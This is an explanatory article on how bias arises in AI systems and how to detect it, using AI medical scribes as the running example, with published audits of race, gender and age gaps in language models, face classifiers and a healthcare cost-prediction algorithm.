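# Bias in AI systems and how to find it, with automated medical scribes as the example

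## What bias in an AI system is, and how a medical scribe works

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is biased when it systematically works for, treats or describes groups of people differently in ways that its task does not justify. Researchers have found such bias in software for recognising faces, ranking job applicants and selecting patients for extra care. AI scribes are a newer case. They record a consultation, turn the speech into text and draft the clinical note, which a clinician checks and signs. A scribe contains several AI systems that run in sequence, and any of them can fail more often for some patients than for others. The resulting note goes into a medical record that other people may rely on for years.

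### What counts as bias

Every scribe makes mistakes, and many of them have nothing to do with bias. If a door slams while a patient is naming a drug, the scribe may leave the name out of the note. This is random error, because it could happen to any patient, and over thousands of consultations it affects all groups about equally. If the scribe leaves out drug names more often when patients have a Nigerian accent, that is bias, and the pattern will become clearer with more recordings.

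An AI system's output can differ between groups without the system being biased. Notes about eighty-year-olds mention cataracts far more often than notes about twenty-year-olds because cataracts are more common in old age, so a scribe that reproduces this difference is working correctly. "Gap" is a useful neutral word for a measured difference that nobody has explained yet. The gap in cataract mentions would point to bias if the scribe wrote "cataract" in notes of consultations where nobody had mentioned one, and did so more often for older patients.

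Statisticians use the word "bias" differently. They call an estimate biased when its average over many repetitions differs from the true value, regardless of how errors are distributed between groups of people. A system can therefore be biased in one sense and not the other. Suppose a scribe records doses 10 mg too high for women and 10 mg too low for men, and is used for equal numbers of each. Its average error is zero, so a statistician would call it unbiased, even though every dose is wrong and the direction of the error depends on the patient's sex. If a scribe instead recorded every dose 10 mg too low, a statistician would call it biased, even though it treated women and men alike.

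Bias between groups can take three forms in a scribe. The best documented is unequal accuracy, where the scribe omits or misrecords more of one group's words than another's. In *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of scribes, Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) cite their earlier research on home-care nurses and their patients. In that research, speech recognition, the automatic conversion of recorded speech into text, was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. They attribute the difference to training data and design choices. This result concerns the transcript, and a later stage of a scribe might repair some of the errors or add to them.

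Unequal treatment of like cases is harder to see. Two patients might describe the same tightness in the chest in the same words, yet one note could read "chest tightness on exertion for three days" and the other "anxious, mentions some chest discomfort". A reader with only one of the notes might find nothing wrong with it, because the bias shows up when the two are compared.

Another form of bias is stereotyped description, in which the note gives a patient a trait based on a stereotype of their group, or describes them in judgemental wording. For example, it may call a patient who mixes up two dates a "poor historian", or one who could not afford the tablets "non-compliant". Clinicians wrote like this long before automated scribes existed. *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 framework for evaluating AI documentation, cites studies of human-written notes in which clinicians more often used stigmatising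 terms for patients from minority backgrounds. A fair check therefore compares the scribe's notes with those clinicians were already writing, to see whether the old pattern has grown, shrunk or moved.

Bias in a medical note can harm a patient through the decisions it leads to or through the description itself. A note that omits a penicillin allergy can lead to the wrong prescription, and one that plays down chest pain can lead to a missed referral. Researchers often call this allocative harm, and it can be counted in missed referrals or late treatment. A patient who reads in her record that she "claims" to be in pain has been insulted, even if her treatment was faultless. This is often called representational harm. In medicine it can easily lead to allocative harm, because the next clinician reads the description before deciding anything.

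Six characteristics come up often in work on scribes and similar systems: race, gender, age, language, culture and income. These characteristics are correlated. For example, migration links language to ethnicity and often to income, and women outnumber men among the very old. An apparent racial gap may therefore come from accent, or from noise in the crowded clinics that poorer patients attend.

Averages can also hide a failure in a subgroup, meaning people who share two or more characteristics. Suppose a scribe writes 1,000 notes, 100 of them about Spanish speakers, of whom 20 are over 75. It leaves out something important in 30% of the notes about those 20 patients and in 5% of the rest. The rate is then 5.5% overall and 10% for all Spanish speakers. A hospital could not tell from either number that nearly a third of its older Spanish-speaking patients have a faulty note.

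### One consultation, step by step

Suppose a woman of 76 sees her family doctor about dizziness that began after she started a new blood-pressure tablet. She speaks mostly Spanish, and her daughter has come to interpret. The doctor has a scribe running on a laptop. Products differ, but *Use of an ambient artificial intelligence tool to improve quality* (Balloch, Sridharan and colleagues, 2024) describes one in enough detail to follow. The researchers tested it with clinicians from Great Ormond Street Hospital in London and actors who played patients and parents.

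The doctor first has to switch the scribe on, and patients can already fare differently at this step. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that general practitioners (GPs) who use scribes do so in 60% of their consultations on average, with a range from 5% to 100%. A doctor might leave the scribe off when somebody is interpreting. Patients can also refuse. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 GPs who used scribes and found that 63% routinely asked for consent. Most of those who asked said that a tenth of patients or fewer declined. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, mentions patients who cannot answer because they arrive intubated or confused. If refusals and doctors' choices cluster in certain groups, those groups drop out of the recordings too. Later tests on saved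 recordings will then mainly cover the patients for whom doctors expected the scribe to work.

**Recording.** In Balloch's study, the clinician's own device recorded the conversation, and the software removed identifying details before sending the audio to a cloud service for transcription. A microphone picks up only sound, so if the woman sways in her chair to show what the dizziness is like, the note can include the movement only if someone describes it aloud. Topaz and colleagues observe that a human scribe in the room might have seen it. Recordings miss the most when patients speak softly, or use gestures because they lack the words in the doctor's language.

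**Speech recognition.** Small errors at this stage can reverse the meaning of what was said. An older dictation system once turned "normal vascular flow" into "no vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. Accent, dialect, speech impairment and switching languages mid-sentence can all make errors more frequent. Among the scribe users Blease and colleagues surveyed, 31% said errors were more common with patients whose first language was not English, 21% named speech impairment and 20% named noisy surroundings. These are doctors' impressions, which nobody checked against recordings, but they are consistent with the measured difference between Black and White patients.

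**Deciding who spoke.** Engineers call this step speaker diarization. Its place in the sequence varies, and *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a 2026 evaluation from England, puts it first, alongside the microphones. Three people speak in the consultation about dizziness, and the daughter speaks sometimes for her mother and sometimes for herself, so "I stopped taking them" could be a translation or a remark about her own medicine. GPs in Blease's survey named consultations with several people present as a problem more often than anything else, at 38%. *Beyond Time Saved* describes the same difficulty in Singapore, where relatives routinely join in medical decisions and families switch between Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and English.

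Balloch and colleagues had a better experience. No participant reported a mix-up of speakers, even though every consultation included both a patient and a parent, and some speakers had Danish, French or North American accents. This is mildly reassuring, but the scribe handled only 24 consultations, all in English and all with actors, and the clinicians who scored the notes had no transcripts to compare them with.

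**Drafting.** A language model then writes the note. Language models are AI models trained on large amounts of text to write text in reply to an instruction. The London tool used OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and gave it the transcript, a note template and guidance on style. The model keeps what looks clinically relevant and drops the rest. In one simulated visit it left out a chat about superheroes, and the clinicians liked this because they could build rapport without cluttering the record.

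The same selection could leave out details that might help explain the symptoms of the woman with dizziness. If she mentions that she is fasting, or that she has been taking the tablets irregularly to make the packet last, a model might drop this as small talk. Topaz and colleagues think a human scribe from the patient's own community may be better at noticing such circumstances. Drafting can also add invented content, such as an examination that nobody carried out, and it determines whether the patient "reports" or "claims" a symptom. Even without a name, a transcript often reveals the patient's sex and rough age to the model.

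Human note-takers also leave out a lot. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home-care nurses in which about half of the problems that patients and nurses discussed were missing from the record.

**The clinician's edits.** The doctor reads and corrects the draft, which in principle catches earlier errors. In Blease's survey, 41% of users said they corrected nearly all of their drafts, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Low figures are hard to interpret, because a doctor may make few corrections either because the drafts have few errors or because they aren't reading carefully. The check is probably weakest where patients need it most. A doctor who misunderstood a patient can't spot the same misunderstanding in the draft, and a consultation through an interpreter leaves less time to read it.

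**The signed record.** Once the clinician signs the draft, it becomes the official account, and nothing on the page shows what was left out. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, expect clinicians to accept the draft as the note unless an error is glaring. Some products make checking easier by linking the note to passages in the transcript. A patient can also read her record and ask for a correction, but this woman would have to do so in English.

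**Later readers and software.** Other clinicians and software will also read the note. Togunwa and Platt trace how an omission or a turn of phrase can pass into quality dashboards, disease registries, billing levels, alerts and models that predict risk. If the note leaves out the woman's dizziness, software that estimates her risk of a fall has less information. Their argument is largely conceptual, and they say that few studies have followed scribe errors this far. The use of software to read notes is growing. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of US physicians said that they used AI to summarise patients' charts, up from 12% in 2024.

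Sometimes the software gives advice before the doctor has settled on a treatment. Of 216 current users who told Derksen and colleagues what they used a scribe for, 20 mentioned clinical decisions, such as possible diagnoses. If the scribe has left out a symptom, the omission can distort that advice.

### How many clinicians use scribes

Surveys of scribe use disagree widely, mostly because their respondents and questions differ. In August 2025, 14% of the 1,003 UK GPs who answered Blease and colleagues were using a scribe. A few weeks later, Derksen and colleagues found 40% among 598 GPs. Use can hardly have tripled in a month. Neither sample was random. One came from a website for doctors, and the other from a market-research company that paid each GP £20 and whose respondents were younger and more often male than GPs in general. Adjusting for sex and role raised the 40% to 43%, so those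 two traits do not explain the difference. The true figure for that autumn may well lie between the two results.

Australian estimates of how many GPs use AI scribes differ, and much of the difference seems to come from the wording of the question. Wisbey (2025), in *GPs AI scribe use doubles in one year*, reported a poll in which use rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026) gives 18.7% of 1,535 GPs. The first poll's question covered scribes "in your general practice", which may include colleagues' use and trials, while the second's was about whether the doctor personally used one in consultations. In Canada, 9.2% of family physicians were actively using scribes in August 2025, according to Zhang (2026), in *How AI is Helping with Physician Paperwork*.

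American hospitals have adopted scribes quickly. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers 2,784 hospitals that kept their records on software from Epic, the largest supplier. By June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one. Individual doctors have been slower to adopt them. In a survey by Doximity, an online network for physicians, 29% of US respondents used ambient listening or scribes around the turn of 2026, up from 20% the previous spring. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* covers more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes, of whom only 32% used them in over half of their visits.

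Adoption also varied with hospitals' finances and location. After adjustment for other characteristics, 67.6% of the Epic hospitals with the strongest operating margins had adopted scribes, compared with 58.0% of those with the weakest. The adjusted rates were 64.7% for metropolitan hospitals and 54.3% for the rest. Experience with scribes is therefore building up faster in better-funded city hospitals than in the hospitals where many poor and rural patients get their care.

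A hospital or practice needs more than a supplier's average accuracy to find out whether a scribe works equally well for all its own patients. It has to choose which groups and failures to test for, and a measure that would show a gap between groups. It then has to test enough cases, check each stage as well as the finished note, and judge whether any gap is real and unjustified. Someone also needs the authority to act on the results.

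## How bias gets into a system

Bias can enter an AI system at any point from data collection to everyday use, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary developers. One finds that her model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women. It had too few examples of women who had heart attacks, and it improves when she adds more. Her colleague finds that his model for choosing laboratory technicians scores women lower. He also adds more women to the data, but this doesn't help because the model learns from ratings that people gave to earlier applicants, and the added ratings are unfair to women in the same way as the originals.

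"A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle" lists seven causes of harm by the stage at which they arise: past unfairness in the world, groups missing from the data, poor measurement, using one model for groups that differ, choices made in training, unrepresentative tests, and using a system in ways it wasn't designed for. A system can have several of these problems at once.

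### People and language missing from the data

Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on average, and errors about a small group have little effect on that average. Suppose 5% of the patients in a dataset are pregnant and the model is wrong about 20% of patients, pregnant or not. Halving the error rate for pregnant patients would lower the overall rate by only half a percentage point. Suresh and Guttag use the example of pregnancy to point out that a model has less data to learn from about a minority even when the sample is drawn perfectly.

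Most training samples represent some groups better than others. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs widely used to train image recognition, took about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Models trained on it were worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from India or Pakistan. A scribe supplier that trains on its customers' recordings could face a similar problem, because better-funded city hospitals have adopted scribes faster and some patients refuse to be recorded.

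More data helps less when the same symptom or word means different things in different groups. Men and women with the same disease may have different symptoms, and a single model may learn mainly the pattern of the larger group. Some patients call diabetes "sugar". A model whose training data mostly uses the word for food could leave "I've had sugar for ten years" out of the patient's history.

Developers also remove data on purpose. Before training a language model, they usually filter out text that looks offensive or badly written. A filter that treats unfamiliar grammar as a sign of poor quality will discard more African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. A list of banned words can remove a frank account of a sexual health problem along with the abuse it was meant to catch. Similarly, a developer who drops every recording that transcribers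 found hard to understand may exclude the speakers who most need better speech recognition.

### Records that carry past unfairness

Data can be complete and accurate and still pass on unfairness. If doctors have doubted some patients more readily than others, their notes accurately record those doubts. A language model trained on the notes can then learn to associate doubtful wording with those kinds of patients.

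Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, measured this pattern in 13 million notes written between 2016 and 2023 by 12,027 clinicians in one health system in the mid-Atlantic United States. The researchers looked for wording that questioned a patient's sincerity, such as "claims" or "insists", or the patient's competence to give a history, such as "poor historian". Their software was trained to count "insists" when a patient "insists he has stopped drinking" but not when a patient insists on seeing a cardiologist.

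Only 0.82% of the notes contained wording that cast doubt on the patient. The odds were 1.29 times as high in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 1.32). Because such wording is rare, the odds ratio is nearly the same as a ratio of frequencies. If 80 in every 10,000 notes about White patients contained it, about 103 in every 10,000 comparable notes about Black patients would. The odds ratio was 1.50 for doubts about competence and 1.16 for doubts about sincerity. Notes about Black patients were also less likely to contain phrases that supported the patient's credibility, such as "good historian" (odds ratio 0.82). Compared with White patients, the overall odds of wording that cast doubt were not clearly different for Hispanic patients (0.99) and were lower for Asian patients (0.85).

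These figures are adjusted for the patient's age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, and diagnoses of substance use disorder or severe mental illness, as well as the department and the clinician's role. Without any adjustment, the ratio for Black patients was 1.55, so these factors account for part of the raw gap. The figures can't show whether a particular doubt was warranted, and Beach and colleagues do not accuse any individual clinician of bias. They had no data on the clinicians' race or gender, and they left out nurses' notes. But "drug seeking" and similar phrases were less likely to appear in notes about Black patients. The researchers suspect that clinicians avoid these terms because they know the stereotype.

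Other studies found a gap in the same direction, although how often the wording appears depends heavily on what researchers count. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found stigmatising language in 2.5% of 48,651 admission notes from one hospital. The probability was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (2024) included milder traditional wording, such as "denies" and "complains". By that standard, most of its 54,936 admission notes contained expressions of doubt, and notes about Black patients were again more likely to contain them.

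### A proxy chosen as the target

Developers often can't train a system to predict what they care about because nobody has measured it, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The best-known failure of a proxy in medicine involves an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

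The algorithm was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059. Testing only the cost predictions would have revealed little wrong with the algorithm. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

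Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 per year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination.

A simplified example shows how this produces unequal care. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $8,000. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score, so the Black patient has to be sicker to qualify for the same help. Better predictions of cost would not remove this difference, and neither did leaving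 race out of the inputs, as the manufacturer had done.

The researchers estimated the effect on selection by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had the final say on enrollment, but they corrected little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

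The researchers then trained three new algorithms that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients each one scored highest.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

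Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. The share of Black patients stayed well below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illness, which an algorithm in practice has to predict.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a first experiment, and the paper described a wider rollout as a goal.

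Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that the study prompted state officials to write to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. They told the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings. UnitedHealth had said when the study came out that the model was highly predictive of cost and was only one of many things that doctors were meant to consider. The model did predict cost well, but that didn't answer the study's criticism. Obermeyer's enrolment figures also suggest that doctors' judgement was a weak safeguard.

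Researchers have since used the same patients to study proxies more generally. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed that giving a model more information can make it worse at predicting the real outcome when it is trained on a proxy. This happens when an input correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the real outcome in the other, after accounting for the other inputs. For example, if two patients have the same recorded diagnoses but one lives far from a clinic, distance predicts lower spending for that patient, who may well have more undiagnosed illness. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers trained simple and complex models to predict cost, then tested how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. Leaving out some inputs could improve both accuracy and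 fairness.

A diagnosis can also be a poor proxy for having a disease. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicted whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. Compared with a fuller measure that included blood tests, the model's scores underestimated the risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. People who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to get a diagnosis. The model underestimated the risk even though its inputs included race and ethnicity.

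### Human ratings used in training

Ratings are also proxies. After a language model learns from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers, which shifts it towards what the raters prefer. If raters favour notes that sound polished and clinical, the model may learn to replace a patient's own description with a tidier one that means something slightly different. This could do the most harm to patients whose speech differs most from the raters' own.

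The choice of raters therefore matters. Suresh and Guttag describe a project on Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts, and these readers recognised meanings in emojis and hashtags that general-purpose software missed. Some phrases that looked aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper.

Suppliers can also collect ratings without asking doctors for them. A supplier might count every draft that a doctor signs unchanged as a good note. If a doctor ran out of time after an interpreted consultation and signed a faulty draft, the system would then be trained to treat that draft as good.

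### Does a model only mirror its data?

Training can add to the bias already in the data. Researchers usually call this amplification when the model's output shows a larger gap than the data does. Suppose 60% of notes about one group describe a worried patient as "anxious" and 40% say "concerned". A model that always picks the more likely word will write "anxious" every time. Shrinking a model to make it cheaper to run can also widen gaps in accuracy. According to research that Suresh and Guttag cite, a model with limited capacity mainly keeps what it has learned about the most frequent features.

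*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) attributes most of the bias in one medical language model to amplification. ClinicalBERT dates from 2019 and predicts missing words instead of writing notes. Its developers further trained BERT, a general-purpose model, on records from a single Boston hospital. Soetan inserted eight combinations of race and gender, such as "Black female", into 98 sentences from those records, then compared the probability the model gave to words such as "refused", "agitated" and "requested", with White men as the reference group.

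For each statistically significant difference, Soetan checked how often the word appeared per 10,000 words of notes about each racial group. Soetan counted the result as a reflection of the data if the model and the notes differed in the same direction, and as amplification if they differed in opposite directions. For example, "requested" appeared 8.46 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 4.49 times in notes about White patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability for Black men than for White men, so this counted as amplification. Soetan classified 21 of the 32 significant results (65.6%) as amplification.

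The audit's definition of amplification is unusual because it covers only reversals. If the notes used a word twice as often for one group and the model used it ten times as often, that would count as reflection. Some reversals might also do no harm. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model made it less likely for Black women. That contradicts the records but also weakens an association that could stigmatise them.

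The 65.6% figure is hard to rely on for other reasons. The audit's tables list only 17 significant results. Under the audit's rule, 13 of these are reversals and three are reflections. The remaining result concerns White women, for whom the audit gives no separate word counts. Five of the 13 reversals depend on differences of less than 0.25 uses per 10,000 words in the notes. The rates for Hispanic and Asian patients appear to come from samples of only about 2,000 words, in which one extra word could change the direction of a result. The audit also gives two sets of rates for "compliance" that point in opposite directions.

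Even a solid reversal wouldn't prove that the model created the bias itself. BERT was trained on general text before any hospital notes, so a pattern missing from the notes could come from that earlier text. The word counts also cover notes as a whole, while the model completed particular sentences, a mismatch Soetan acknowledges as a limitation.

The audit gives a reason to test a model's output as well as its training data, because the two can be biased in different directions. It can't show how much of the bias in medical language models comes from amplification, or that better-balanced data would fail to reduce it. It is even weaker evidence about current scribes, whose models write whole notes and have usually been trained further on human ratings. The result may be more relevant to Beach's study, which used a version of ClinicalBERT to detect wording that expresses doubt. Beach and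 colleagues thought the software's accuracy was unlikely to differ by race, but the audit suggests this is worth checking.

### Tests and everyday use

A test that includes too few people from some groups can miss bias already in the model. Suresh and Guttag give the example of commercial software that analysed faces and performed much worse on dark-skinned women, who made up only 7.4% of the images in one common test set and 4.4% in another. If software is right about 65% of a group that makes up 4.4% of the test and 99% of everybody else, its overall accuracy is still 97.5%. Developers who compete on overall accuracy have little reason to improve results for the smaller group. Common tests of speech recognition have often underrepresented some groups too.

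A system that passed a fair test can still cause harm when people use it for something else. Some scores were designed to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but US courts have also used them to help decide the length of a sentence. For a scribe, the change may be less obvious. A product tested on conversations between one doctor and one patient might end up in a clinic where relatives interpret for patients. A hospital might also feed notes written for the next doctor into software that predicts which patients will miss appointments. A note that a patient "did not take her tablets" could then count against her when she couldn't afford them.

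Using a system can also add bias to future training data. Once clinicians sign a scribe's drafts, the notes join the records that developers may use to train later models. If the scribe leaves out more of what some patients say, a model trained on those notes will have less information about those patients, even if they come to the clinic as often as everyone else.

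## Choosing what to look for: race, gender and age

Nobody can test a scribe for every possible harm to every group of patients. Past audits of other AI systems can help an investigator choose where to start. So can research on unequal care by human clinicians, because language models learn from what people have written. Many of the audits tested models that developers have since replaced, so their results are a reason to run a test, but investigators can't use them to predict what a current scribe will do or which group it will favour.

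The published results are probably also skewed towards finding bias. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024, and 22 of them reported bias. They warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published.

### Race: advice on treating pain

Pain is a natural place to look for racial bias because no scan or blood test can measure it. Clinicians have to interpret what patients tell them, and US studies have repeatedly found that patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less pain treatment than White patients.

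*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used counterfactual tests, in which a system receives the same case more than once with only the person's group changed. Each case had eight versions, covering White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. One set of prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and another conveyed them through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment, and the researchers compared the answers for each version with those for the White man.

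The first study tested four models, each small enough to run on a single workstation, on six cases. The second tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, and added 50 cases written by a clinician. It ran some models with more than one setting, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations.

Neither study found the pattern seen in human care. When researchers make hundreds of comparisons, some will look significant by chance. None of the second study's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for this. In the 50 clinician-written cases, the largest gap in pain ratings was 0.17 points.

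When the researchers corrected for chance within each model instead, six gaps remained, all favouring Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain about 0.15 points higher than White men's, with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, it also offered opioids to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. Two other models rated Black women's pain slightly higher, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B by 0.16 points and Reflection AI's Beam by 0.17. Pain ratings were not consistently higher for women or for men.

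The evidence on opioids is weaker than the evidence on pain ratings. The first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. In the second, about half of the configurations that answered the clinician's cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered one to anyone else more often. An opioid was the expected answer in all 50 cases, so the test couldn't show whether a model refuses opioids fairly when refusing is correct.

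The result is still fairly current. Beam came out in October 2026, although the GPT, Claude and Gemini versions were small models that already had successors. Earlier researchers found differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but found none in GPT-4 and Gemini using 40 real cases. Newer models may well no longer show the most obvious form of this bias, at least when they answer short, direct questions. A scribe has a different task, and its drafts could still contain the wording that casts doubt on Black patients in human-written notes.

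In a trial run of this audit, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. Because they weren't assessing the pain themselves, their ratings couldn't show bias. A scribe test has the same weakness if the patient says "eight out of ten" and the scribe only has to write it down. If the patient instead describes how the pain wakes her at night, the scribe has to interpret what she says, and bias can show up in that interpretation.

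The researchers also used more than one name for each group. Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the gap came from one of the two White men's names. The other patients scored an average of 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the effect of his name would have looked like a racial gap.

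Models can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Ministral 3 14B gave different pain ratings in about 35% of pairs when it received the same prompt twice with different random settings. A tester therefore needs to repeat unchanged cases to measure this variation before attributing a change to race.

The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. One model recommended the higher opioid dose for the White man in 6% of its responses, and another did so in 93%. Even the same Gemma model recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often when run through an online service than when run as a compressed copy on the researchers' own machine. A hospital should therefore test the exact version it uses, and test again if the supplier changes the underlying model.

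### Gender: from faces to job applications

The best-known audit of gender bias, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. Existing photo collections contained few darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The table gives the share of faces each product labelled wrongly.

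| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Anyone who tested Face++ on men alone would have found no skin-colour gap. It was also hard to tell from the overall error rates that two of the products were wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women.

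Differences in photo quality could have explained the result, because the Nordic portraits tended to be sharper. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within the South African portraits, which were more even in quality, and the products still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women. Someone testing a scribe can similarly compare patients recorded in the same rooms with the same microphones. The error rates describe software from 2017, so they are out of date.

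Gender Shades found worse results for women, but audits of language models that screen job applicants often find the opposite. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair were identical except for the name, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, the rate of yes answers was 1.92 percentage points higher for men than for women. Ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, showed no clear gap.

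The results for race followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, while newer models either favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that later training on human preferences first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutral. That fits the sequence of OpenAI models they tested, but they did not examine the training.

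The preference for women also appears outside the United States. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese applications, five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored women higher on average, although the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

Published audits disagree partly because they test different models, but audits of the same model can disagree too. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive gender and racial bias in how it screened CVs. The other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

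The outcome that researchers measure can determine whether a model appears to favour women or men. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as better qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them. Some models offered women about 89 cents for every dollar they offered otherwise identical men.

The format of the question matters too. *Fragile preferences* had models choose between two candidates. GPT-4o mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. Always listing the woman in that position would have made the model's preference for the position look like a very strong preference for women.

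These disagreements are a reason to measure several features of a scribe's notes and to look for gaps in both directions. For example, notes about women could include more of what the patient said than notes about men, and still attribute more of the patient's symptoms to anxiety. A tester who uses another language model to choose the better of two notes should present each pair in both orders.

### Age: voices, pictures and CVs

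Researchers have tested for age bias less often. Only two of the 24 studies that Omar and colleagues reviewed covered it, and Young and Matthews kept the age fixed within each of their cases. Age bias deserves more attention, partly because older workers are already suing over hiring software. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage in which a patient's age led models to change priorities in harmful ways, while race did not.

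A patient's voice can reveal her age to a model, even if nobody mentions it. In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) tested six models that take in speech directly. They turned 170 written cases into synthetic speech, using 36 voice profiles that varied in age, gender and emotion, and asked the models whether each patient needed surgery. The words of each case were the same in every voice. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model from Alibaba, recommended surgery in 85.3% of cases when the voice was young and 73.5% when it was old.

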